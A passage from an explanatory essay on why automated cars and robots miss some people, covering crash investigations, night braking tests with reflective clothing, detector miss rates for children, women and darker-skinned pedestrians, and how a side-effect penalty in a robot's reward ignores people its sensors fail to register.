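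Police statements to other reporters support a weaker claim. An unnamed official said the robot's sensors were meant to find boxes. Based on security footage, the official said the man was carrying a box when he came close to the robot, and that this had probably triggered it. Police were also considering human error, according to SunStar's *Robot crushes worker to death*. Kang Jin-gi, who headed investigations at the local police station, said the robot was not an advanced AI system but "a machine that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets", as CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) reported.

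If the unnamed official was right, the sensors may have worked as intended, because there really was a box. The robot would then have had no category for people, so it would have missed every person by design rather than mistaken this man for a box. A machine like that is safe only while something else, such as a fence or a switch that cuts the power, keeps people out of its reach. A technician testing the sensors is one of the few people with a reason to be inside the fence while the arm can move.

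These statements come from the first days of the investigation and do not establish a cause, so the death is poor evidence that a classifier mistook a person for an object. But as in Tempe, the machine had a rule for the object and none that fitted the person holding it. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle, and the technician was apparently carrying a box.

### Fog, glare and dust

A camera can also fail to capture a person. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a system that drives the car while a human driver supervises. Tesla had reported four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to Fortune's *Fog, dust and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (2024). By March 2026, the count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA (2026) then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis,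 a more thorough stage, covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

NHTSA alleges that FSD does not detect when its cameras' view has become poor and does not warn the driver properly. It does not fault the cameras for failing to see through fog, which no ordinary camera can do. A planner receives the same input from an empty road as from a road whose pedestrians are hidden in glare. Unless another part of the software estimates how far the cameras can currently see, nothing prompts the car to slow down or hand over to the driver. NHTSA wrote that the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest drivers may not have realised that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

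In July 2026 the investigation was still open and NHTSA was collecting evidence. In its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object and the greatest at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise each condition and alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise. Tesla had moved to a camera-only system in 2021, and NHTSA has asked for all the material behind an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of that approach.

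Tesla has since changed how the software handles poor visibility, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. The defect remains an allegation. Answers to NHTSA's questions about distance would help a lot in determining whether it exists, by showing how much warning a driver could have had.

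### Dark clothes and reflective clothes

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes ordinary darkness on the grounds that headlights can deal with it. Tests of automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in its Volvos, suggest that headlights are often not enough. According to *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), these systems reduce police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%, but earlier research found no reduction on unlit roads at night.

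Kidd and Spivey, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, wanted to know whether street lighting or conspicuous clothing would help. They drove three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy crossed from the near side of the road in some runs and from the far side in others. It wore one of four outfits:

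- black clothing
- black clothing with a reflective running jacket
- black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints
- white clothing

The researchers also tested the crosswalk with no lighting, at 10 lux and at 20 lux, the level that US federal guidance recommends. The table gives the average speed reduction for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A value of 0% means the car hit the dummy without slowing.

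| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru stopped before hitting the dummy in every run except one. In that run, with reflective strips at 10 lux, it slowed by 82%. A production car of the same year could therefore do the task.

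The lighting results help separate two kinds of failure. When the dummy wore black, extra lighting and high beams each helped both the Honda and the Mazda. That looks like a sensing problem, since the dummy reflected too little light. With reflective strips, the dummy reflected plenty of light, and extra lighting made no difference. The signal probably reached the camera, but the software failed to find a person in it. Kidd and Spivey suspect that bright strips on black cloth appeared as separate segments rather than one human figure, though they did not establish this. Strips on the joints help human drivers because the drivers recognise the moving pattern as a person walking.

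The study was small, with three cars and at most three runs in each condition. Testing also stopped early when a car kept failing or kept succeeding. The strips were on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow clothing, which might keep the outline of the body intact.

The American Automobile Association (AAA) tested real work clothing later that year. In AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), engineers drove four newer cars at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing the road at walking pace. The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. At night, the cars used only their low beams, with no street lighting. When a car sounded a warning, the driver lifted off the accelerator but did not brake. The table shows how many of five runs ended without a collision.

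| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four, out of 20 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

In its five night runs with the high-visibility dummy, the Honda gave no warning, did not brake, and hit the dummy at full speed. In daylight, it had stopped every time for the same dummy in the same clothes. The reflective material, which shines only when headlights hit it, is therefore a more likely cause than the fluorescent cloth alone. The Tesla's two daytime collisions with the dummy in ordinary clothes were a different kind of failure. The car warned the driver in all five runs under those conditions, so it had registered the dummy, but it never applied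 the brakes itself.

Results have improved since 2019, when earlier versions of these four models hit the dummy in all 16 runs of the same AAA night test without braking. Three of the four newer cars did as well or better with reflective clothing, so the claim that it makes pedestrians invisible to cars is too broad, but a road worker cannot tell which kind of car is approaching.

### People unlike the test dummy

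Before these tests, IIHS had given the CR-V an "advanced" rating, its second highest, for avoiding pedestrians at night. The adult and child dummies in the rating test wore black shirts and blue trousers. A manufacturer could score well on that test with a system that did not respond to a dummy in reflective strips.

Standard dummies hold more than clothing constant. AAA's adult dummy represents an average man, 71 inches (180 cm) tall and 20 inches (51 cm) wide, walking upright at 5 km/h straight across the road. Testing organisations use dummies built to detailed specifications so that they resemble a person to cameras and radar and different laboratories can compare results. Kidd and Spivey warn that these specifications may encourage manufacturers to design their algorithms too narrowly, and recommend a wider range of clothing.

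Their argument applies to bodies and movements as well. A wheelchair user sits much lower than the standard dummy, has a frame and wheels around her legs, and moves without a walking motion. Someone lying in the road has no upright outline. Someone pushing a pram or a trolley forms one large shape with it, as Herzberg did with her bicycle. Neither the IIHS tests nor AAA's included any of these people, so good results in them are no evidence that a car would brake for a wheelchair user.

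The evidence is somewhat better for people pushing bicycles and people on the ground. In Thatcham's trials, the standard Volvo braked for a dummy pushing a bicycle. The evidence about people on the ground comes from Cruise's recall. Exponent found that the low position of the woman's body hid most of her from the lidars just before impact. The same problem would affect anyone who had fallen close to the car. A better classifier would not help, because the sensors would still receive almost nothing to classify.

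### What a low injury rate leaves open

Despite these failures, there is evidence that driverless cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the driverless cars of Waymo, Google's sister company, with human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The researchers work for Waymo, but the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and the difference is too large to dismiss. Cruise's cars drove much less. Among their 1,113 reported conflicts, NHTSA counted five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injury. In all five, the car had acted to avoid the collision.

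A city that replaced its human drivers with cars like Waymo's would probably have far fewer injured pedestrians, even if the software still contained failures like those above. But the overall rate reveals little about which failures those are, partly because the most serious ones are so rare. Cruise estimated that a collision like the one in San Francisco, with a risk of serious injury, would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, as Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported. If such events happen independently at a steady rate, the chance that a fleet meets none of them is

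P(none) = e^(−miles driven ÷ average miles between events).

A fleet that drove 56.7 million miles would have a 57% chance of never encountering a fault that shows up once per 100 million miles on average. Every car would still have the fault, since they all run the same software.

Deaths are rarer still. AAA cites an estimate of 7,318 pedestrians killed by motor vehicles in the United States in 2023. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, so about one pedestrian is killed per 440 million miles. A fleet as deadly as the average human driver would be expected to kill about 0.13 pedestrians in 56.7 million miles. A record of no deaths over that distance is therefore almost no evidence about the fleet's death rate, although injuries are common enough that a fall in them is good evidence about the injury rate.

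An average can also improve while one part of it gets much worse. In AAA's night tests, high-visibility clothing raised the number of avoided collisions from 12 in 20 to 13 in 20, even though the Honda stopped responding altogether. The 27% reduction in crashes from automatic braking similarly combines a benefit in good light with little or none on dark roads, and about three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in the dark.

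The smaller the group, the more an average can hide. Suppose, purely for illustration, that wheelchair users make up 1% of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure, and that a driverless fleet injures them three times as often as human drivers do. The fleet could still report 92% fewer pedestrian injuries overall, provided it injured everyone else about 95% less often:

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.08.

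More miles of driving would reveal a gap in detecting wheelchair users only if someone recorded which of the injured people used wheelchairs. A track test with a seated dummy could reveal it in an afternoon.

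## Do detectors miss some groups of people more often?

To look for these gaps without waiting for injuries, researchers label the people in street photographs by group and count how many in each group a detector misses. The studies below did this for age, sex and skin tone, but not for disability. They found that detectors miss children much more often than adults. The evidence about women is weaker, and the best-known finding about people with darker skin has not held up.

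### How to measure a gap

A disparity in miss rates compares the miss rate for one group with the miss rate for another, either by subtracting or by dividing:

difference = miss rate for children − miss rate for adults

ratio = miss rate for children ÷ miss rate for adults

In rounded figures, the detector Faster R-CNN misses 26% of children and 5% of adults, while another detector, CSP, misses 50% of children and 38% of adults. The difference between the two miss rates is 21 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 12 for CSP, and the ratio is about 5 for Faster R-CNN and 1.3 for CSP. CSP therefore looks fairer on both measures, yet it misses nearly twice as many children.

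The difference measures extra misses. Out of every hundred children, A misses 21 more than it would if it detected them as reliably as adults. The ratio measures how unevenly misses are distributed between the groups. One can rise while the other falls, so a claim that a bias "grew" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it refers to. Neither includes false alarms, because a false alarm involves no person whose age or skin tone could be recorded.

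Both measures depend on what counts as finding someone. Under the usual rule, the overlap between the detector's box and the true box, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover, must be more than 0.5. If the detector's box is the right size but is shifted sideways by a fraction *s* of its width, the overlap is (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 + *s*), so the box passes if the shift is less than a third of its width. Some tests require an overlap of 0.75, which allows a shift of only a seventh of the width.

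This rule allows less error for smaller people. A detector can be 10 pixels off for an adult who is 30 pixels wide, but only 6 pixels off for a child who is 18 pixels wide. Some of the children counted as missed may therefore have been detected but located inaccurately.

### Two studies from 2019

The claim about skin tone goes back to *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019). The researchers used BDD100K, a collection of driving images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They sorted pedestrians into lighter-skinned (types 1 to 3) and darker-skinned (types 4 to 6) groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how easily skin burns. Labels for people who appeared small were too inconsistent to use, so the researchers kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 387 lighter-skinned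 and 100 darker-skinned people in the test images.

They reported average precision instead of miss rates. This score rises when a detector finds more of the people present and raises fewer false alarms. The table gives the average score for eight versions of two popular detectors.

| Overlap required | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 67.1% | 55.9% |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 91.4% |

At the usual overlap of 0.5, the gap almost disappears, and two of the eight versions did slightly better on darker-skinned people. So the detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin. Less accurate boxes could still cause harm, since a planner may use them to work out where someone is standing, but they are a different failure from missing the person.

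The sample was also small. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score based on 100 people is only accurate to within 17 points, which is more than the 11-point gap they found. To confirm a gap of 5 points, they would have needed about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. They were somewhat reassured that the gap appeared in every model and in the larger set of training images. But all eight models were tested on the same 100 people, so if those people happened to be in harder scenes, all eight would have done worse on them.

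A few months later, in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) labelled the age and sex of people in a well-known set of pedestrian photographs. Brandão then compared the published results of 33 detection methods, only two of which were deep neural networks. Twenty-seven methods, including the 24 best, missed children more often than adults. On average, the miss rate was 4 percentage points higher for children, a ratio of 1.3. (The paper says "0.04 percentage points", but 0.04 is a fraction, equal to 4 percentage points.) The average gap for women was 1 percentage point and was not statistically significant.

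About 41 of the 589 labelled boxes in the photographs (7%) showed children, so a gap of 4 percentage points amounts to fewer than two children. Brandão's significance test treated the 33 methods as independent evidence, although all were scored on the same children. The photographs showed city streets but were not taken from a car, and one person did all the labelling. The result justified a larger study but is weak evidence by itself.

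### The larger study

In *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight deep-learning detectors on 8,311 images from four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K. Four of the detectors were designed to find many kinds of object, and four were built specifically for pedestrians.

Two annotators independently labelled the age and sex of people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. This produced 20,115 age labels, 591 of them for children, and 16,070 sex labels. For skin tone, the team reused Wilson's labels for 3,513 people in BDD100K, of whom 789 had darker skin.

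On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. The differences and ratios in the table follow from the miss rates.

| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | General | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.36% | 44.33% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
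| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.58% | 46.53% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average | | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

No detector in the table is close to the average. The general detectors missed children three to five times as often as adults. The pedestrian detectors missed children at most 1.5 times as often as adults, because they also missed many adults. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN had the highest ratios of child to adult miss rates, but they also missed the fewest children, about one in four.

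The gap between children and adults is too large and too consistent to be chance. It was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Faster R-CNN missed 26% of the 591 children, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so its true miss rate for children in images like these would be at least four times its rate for adults.

On average, the detectors missed 20.32% of men and 21.52% of women, which was not a significant difference. In daylight there was almost no gap. At night, the detectors missed 33.20% of men and 36.57% of women. All eight detectors missed women more often, and the difference was significant for six of them. The cause is unclear. The gap also widened in images with less contrast, but women and men might differ in clothing, height or distance from the camera in ways that matter more in the dark.

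The detectors missed 30.15% of lighter-skinned people and 29.71% of darker-skinned people, a gap of 0.44 points that is far too small to be statistically significant. The gap tended, however, to run in opposite directions for the two types of detector. All four general detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points, and the gap was significant for three of them. Three of the four pedestrian detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points, but these gaps could be due to chance in a sample of this size.

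The pedestrian detectors' results on skin tone deserve little weight. They missed between 43% and 65% of the people in this comparison, even though everyone in it appeared large in the image, which suggests that the detectors are probably a poor match for the dataset.

Neither Wilson and colleagues nor Li and colleagues found a meaningful average gap by skin tone at an overlap threshold of 0.5, the measure both used. Their results seem to disagree only where they used different measures.

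### The skin-tone finding that disappeared

Many people will have heard the opposite, because the first version of Li's paper, from August 2023, reported a substantial gap. King's College London's news release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, added that the bias against people with dark skin increased significantly in low light and low contrast. The OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards also lists the finding, under *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023), with headlines such as "Driverless cars worse at detecting kids, dark-skinned individuals on street".

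Images without rain allow the most direct comparison between the paper's two versions. The table gives the share of each group that the detectors missed.

| Detector | First version, lighter skin | First version, darker skin | Revised, lighter skin | Revised, darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5% | 33.7% | 4.2% | 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8% | 33.2% | 6.6% | 3.8% |
| Average of the other six | 32.2% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 33.3% |
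| Average of all eight | 26.1% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 25.9% |

Almost the whole gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. They missed a third of darker-skinned people in the first version and fewer than one in twenty-five in the revised version. Results for the other six detectors hardly changed. YOLOX and RetinaNet are one-stage detectors, which find and classify objects in a single pass, and the first version had concluded that detectors of this type discriminate against people with dark skin.

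The most likely reason for the change is an error in how the team first ran or scored those two detectors. This is an inference from the numbers, but it fits other changes between the versions. In the same weather, YOLOX's miss rate for adults fell from 28% to 10%, and RetinaNet's fell from 22% to 12%. The finding about children still holds, with an average gap of 22 points in the first version and 21 in the revised one.

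The results did not support the claim about low light either. In the revised version, the detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often at night, by about 3 points. The detectors also did better on darker-skinned people in Wilson's few night images, although only 15 darker-skinned people appeared in them. Some specialists still repeat the opposite claim. For example, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites Wilson's study as evidence of lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light.

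Results for newer detectors are consistent with the revised paper. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used YOLOv11 to find people in a huge collection of web images and found no systematic difference in its performance by gender or race. Web images differ from road scenes, though, and the check does not settle whether detectors miss children more often.

Results for face detection differ from those for pedestrian detection. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026) reports that earlier face detection studies disagree about whether performance is worse for men or women, but consistently find that detectors do worse on people with dark skin. One plausible reason for the difference is that skin fills most of the box around a face, whereas a pedestrian's box contains mainly clothing and the outline of a body.

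A system can also detect two people equally well and then treat them differently, and equalizing its miss rates would not correct that. Some researchers now test general-purpose models that process images and text as drivers by asking them whether the car should yield. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026), Qwen-2.5-VL yielded to 7% of pedestrians with "fair white" skin and to none with "dark" skin.

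### Why detectors miss children

The usual explanation is that children are shorter and so fill fewer pixels. Detectors do badly on small boxes, and Li and colleagues found that children and undetected people both tend to have them. This fits the explanation but does not show how much of the gap is due to size. Measuring that would require comparing children with adults who are far enough away to appear equally tall in the image. Brandão tried to reduce the effect of size by using only people near the camera, but a nearby child is still smaller than a nearby adult.

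The average gap between the miss rates for children and adults was already 22.5 points by day, so darkness is not the main cause. The gap rose to 25.5 points at night, and Li and colleagues conclude that low light amplifies the bias against children. But the ratio of the children's miss rate to the adults' fell from 2.2 to 1.7, because the miss rate for adults doubled. The night figures are less certain because the main night dataset has only 68 labelled children. Rain made almost no difference to the gap, but the rainy images seem to include only about twenty children.

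Occlusion, when something hides part of a person, cannot explain much of the gap in these tests because the researchers left out people who were substantially hidden. When Wilson removed everyone who was partly hidden, the skin-tone gap in box accuracy grew slightly. Occlusion may matter a great deal on a real street, though. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. On average, the miss rate rose by 21 points when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, by 12 points for a wrist, elbow or shoulder, and by 5 points for an eye, ear or the nose.

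A partly hidden pedestrian is typically standing behind a parked car with only the upper body showing. A car that hides an adult to the hips may hide a small child completely. Tests that leave out hidden people therefore probably understate how much harder it is to detect children than adults in traffic.

Posture is another candidate. Brandão suggested that children are difficult because they run, play and bend down to pick things up. The same European study lends this only partial support. Posture did matter, but the detectors did worse on people in quiet poses:

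| Harder to find | Easier to find | Average gap in miss rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Knee bent or legs apart | 6.8 |
| Both elbows fairly straight | An elbow sharply bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |

A running child has bent knees, which on these figures should make her easier to detect. A child standing still at the kerb might be harder to detect. The study did not separate people who were sitting or crouching, so Brandão could still be right about them. The gap for side views matters at any age, because a person crossing in front of a car is usually side-on to it, as Herzberg was.

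Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall, and the posture gaps remained about the same. This rules out size as the reason for those gaps. Size could still be the reason detectors miss children, which the check couldn't test because the data had no age labels.

The remaining explanation is that detectors have had too few examples of some groups to learn from. Children made up only 3% of the age labels in Li's study, but those labels describe test images, and children may be more or less common in the images used to train the detectors. Wilson and colleagues found some evidence that scarcity matters. When they retrained a detector so that each darker-skinned person counted three times as much, its score for that group at the strict overlap rose from 53.5% to 58.3%. The score for lighter-skinned people also rose, from 59.8% to 63.4%, so the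 gap narrowed only slightly.

Detectors do not always miss smaller groups more often. Darker-skinned people were 22% of those labelled for skin tone, and the detectors found them about as often as everyone else. In the European study, the detectors missed the three-quarters of pedestrians with fairly straight elbows more often than those with a bent elbow. More training on pedestrians can also narrow one gap and widen another. At a strict confidence threshold, it narrowed a YOLOv12 detector's gap for leg position from 12.6 to 6.8 points but widened its gap between side and back views from 7.7 to 11.5.

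Size is probably the largest part of the answer for children, then, with scarcity adding to it.

### Whether size excuses the gap

If someone made the missing comparison and found that detectors miss a child exactly as often as an adult who looks equally small, the detectors would be responding to the number of pixels rather than to age. One could argue that this is not bias, because a camera also finds an adult less easily at 80 metres than at 40, and nobody thinks that is unfair to the adult.

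The trouble is that a distant adult soon becomes a near one, and has time to, while a child at the same place in the road stays small. Consider an invented detector that needs a person to be a certain number of pixels tall. If it first finds a 175 cm adult at 50 metres, it first finds a 120 cm child at

50 × 120 ÷ 175 ≈ 34 metres.

A car travelling at 45 mph and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop, as in the Tempe calculation. The system has about a second to spare before it must brake for the adult, but only about a quarter of a second for the child. Controlling for size explains the child's extra risk, but she still faces that risk because of a characteristic that she cannot change and that every designer knows about.

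The gap would still be unfair to the child if the designer could have reduced it at a reasonable cost, and here the designer could. The same car needs only 9 metres to stop from 25 mph, which leaves more than two seconds even for the child. A sharper camera would also help. The comparison would determine which remedy to choose. If size is the whole cause, adding photographs of children to the training set will achieve little, and the designer should spend the money on resolution or make the car drive more slowly where children are likely to be.

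A better objection to using the gap as the measure of unfairness is that a designer can close it by missing more adults. In Li's study, CSP had the smallest gap between children and adults, measured as either a difference or a ratio, but it missed half the children. A parent would choose Faster R-CNN over CSP, even though Faster R-CNN's ratio was five to one. Brandão similarly found in 2019 that the best method overall had one of the widest gaps but still detected more children than the runner-up.

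Li and colleagues argue that fairness and performance can improve together, because the gaps between groups tended to be smaller in conditions where the detectors worked well, such as daylight. This holds for the gap between children and adults when the light changes, but not across the eight detectors they tested. The general detectors missed fewer people but had wider gaps. For a person in the road, the miss rate for her own group matters most, and the gap is useful mainly as a warning that a good overall figure does not apply to her.

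### Cars that do not rely on a single image

Li's paper describes its subject as autonomous driving systems, but the tests covered eight publicly available detectors, each processing one camera image at a time. A car has several more chances to detect a child.

The simplest is another look. If the errors in successive images were independent, the chance of missing someone three times in a row would be the cube of the miss rate. For Faster R-CNN that gives

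children: 0.2606³ ≈ 1.8%

adults: 0.0524³ ≈ 0.014%

If errors were independent from one image to the next, the difference in miss rates would shrink from 21 points to less than 2, while the ratio would grow from 5 to over 120. Real errors are not independent, since the detector may miss the same child again for the same reason. She becomes easier to detect as the car approaches and she looks larger, but a car that detects her only then has found her later. Tests on single images cannot show where a real system falls between fully independent and fully repeated errors.

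Many driverless cars also carry lidar and radar. Neither depends on street lights, and skin tone should affect them much less than it affects a camera. But fewer laser pulses land on a child than on an adult at the same distance, so some of the gap between children and adults would probably remain. Brandão points out that unbalanced training data can also affect software that interprets lidar, and calls for separate tests.

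These sensors at least make it less likely that a child goes entirely undetected. Brandão's claim that a miss by the perception system would most likely lead to a collision is too pessimistic for a car that brakes for any solid object in its path. But as in Tempe, software that detects a child without recognising her as a person may still fail to predict that she will run into the lane.

The camera results apply most directly to cars that rely on cameras alone, as Tesla's do. Even for those cars the evidence is indirect, because Tesla uses its own networks and combines images over time. The fairest test of a particular car is to drive it towards a child dummy and an adult dummy at the same speed and in the same light, and compare how early it brakes. Unlike a test on photographs, this covers all the car's sensors and software together. The insurance institute's rating test for pedestrian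 braking already includes both dummies.

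## What happens to an unregistered person in an option-preservation penalty

When a detector misses a child, the option-preservation penalty can also omit her, even though this term in the machine's objective was meant to protect her.

### The reward and its list of others

One version of the reward that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose lists the others one by one. On the step that completes the machine's task, the reward is

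r′(s, a, s′) = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Σᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s′)

and on every earlier step it is just α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′). The symbols mean:

- s is the state of the world before the machine acts, a is the action and s′ is the state afterwards.
- r₁ is the machine's own reward for that step, and α₁ is the weight on it.
- i is a position in the list of agents, and αᵢ is the weight on agent i, which the paper calls a caring coefficient.
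- Vᵢⱼ(s′) is the total reward that agent i can still expect from state s′ onwards, according to the j-th guess about what agent i wants.
- P(Vᵢⱼ) is the probability that this guess is the right one.
- γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The inner sum is a best estimate of how well agent i can still do in the world as the machine leaves it. The outer sum weights these estimates and adds them up. The machine is agent 1, so the outer sum also covers its own future, which the examples below leave out. The other agents count only at the end because the paper assumes they start to act once the machine has finished. For agents that act at the same time, the paper replaces Vᵢⱼ with the reward that agent i receives at each step.

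Leaving a person out of the list has the same effect as giving her a weight of zero, however large her loss. The paper also has a variant that considers only the worst-off agent, but it takes the minimum over the same list, so an omitted person's loss still isn't counted.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues take the list as given. If a real robot filled it from its sensors, any of the failures in perception described above could delete an entry. (A list can also contain things that are not agents, which causes the opposite problem.)

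One simulation shows the effect of a weight of zero. Three agents want to reach an exit, and agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path. Each agent loses 1 unit per step, and agent 2 loses 20 units whenever somebody walks through the garden. With a weight of 0 on agent 2, the acting agent walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around. With a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 units to build a fence, because agent 3 would otherwise trample the garden later, and the weighted loss of 10 × 20 = 200 is more than 50. The fence makes agent 3 take the longer path too.

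### The blocked doorway

Suppose the delivery robot has finished its round and needs somewhere to wait. Waiting in the laundry room doorway saves it 3 units compared with going back to its bay. A resident is inside the laundry room. Her prospects are worth 50 units if the doorway is clear and nothing if the robot blocks it. Both weights and the discount factor are 1, and the robot knows her value function for certain.

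| | Robot's own reward | Her prospects | Score if she is registered | Score if she is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the doorway clear | 0 | 50 | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 |
| Block the doorway | 3 | 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 |

The robot goes back to its bay if it has registered her and blocks the doorway if it hasn't. The last column omits her loss, so the robot would still block the doorway even if she stood to lose 5,000 units.

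No increase in the weights will help someone who isn't in the list, but once she is in it, she needs very little weight. The robot leaves the doorway clear as long as 50α is more than 3, or α is above 0.06. The threshold was even lower in the simulated workshop with a single key, when both agents worked at the same time. The first agent lost 1 unit by returning the key and saved the second agent 90, so any weight above 1/90, or about 0.011, was enough. A designer who is unsure how much weight to give strangers can therefore set it much too low and still often get the right behaviour.

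The penalty can even make things worse for her. Suppose the robot could also save 3 units by waiting in front of the lift, where a registered neighbour would lose 5 units. If the robot gives no weight to others, it is indifferent between the lift and the laundry room. Once it counts the neighbour's loss, the lift scores 3 − 5 = −2 and the laundry room still scores 3, so the robot always chooses the laundry room and the loss falls on the person it failed to register.

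### A distribution instead of a list

On the final step, the version of the reward that uses a probability distribution instead of a list is

r(s, a, s′) = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · V(s′)

where V runs over a set of possible value functions, P(V) is the probability of each, and α₂ is a single weight for all of them.

The distribution solves part of the problem. Suppose the designers assign a 10% probability to the value function of somebody who is in the laundry room. Blocking the doorway then adds an average penalty of 0.1 × 50 = 5 units, which is more than the 3 it saves, so the robot goes back to its bay. It does so whether or not its cameras have detected anyone, because the calculation doesn't depend on what they detected that night.

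The result still depends on the distribution the designers choose. If they had put the probability at 1%, the average loss would be only 0.5 units and the robot would block the doorway. The threshold of 0.06 now applies to the weight multiplied by the probability, so people with unusual needs lose protection first.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues showed this in an experiment with a related reward, which counts how many others can still carry out a task. An agent uses a key to collect a package, then must leave the key for the next agent, who is equally likely to be any of five. Two of the five can enter Room 1, four can enter Room 2, and all five can enter a common area that is further away. When the reward has a weight of 1, the agent leaves the key in Room 1. At a weight of 5, it chooses Room 2. It leaves the key in the common area, where the fifth agent can get it, only when the weight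 is 25, even though the distribution included the fifth agent at every weight.

A stricter variant replaces the average with the worst case, which is the lowest value that any value function with a probability above zero gives to the final state. The resident would then get the same protection whether her value function had a probability of one in a million or 10%, as long as nobody else's prospects were worse than hers. If the distribution also includes someone whose prospects are very poor whatever the robot does, that person sets the minimum, and the doorway no longer affects it. A value function that nobody thought of still has a probability of zero, so the worst case leaves it out.

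The published experiments don't test how well anyone can choose the distribution. In most of them, the acting agent knows the next agent's value function for certain. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a workshop paper by the same team (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues), warns that with an unsuitable distribution, the machine may fail to avoid side effects or may cause new ones in a misguided attempt to help.

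For something as simple as a doorway, designers can assume that somebody is behind every door. Fire rules similarly require exits to stay clear even when nobody seems to need them. Under this assumption, the robot gives up its 3 units every night, even when the laundry room is empty. That loss seems small here, but it would be large for a car that had to assume a pedestrian behind every parked van.

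### A bystander in view but left out

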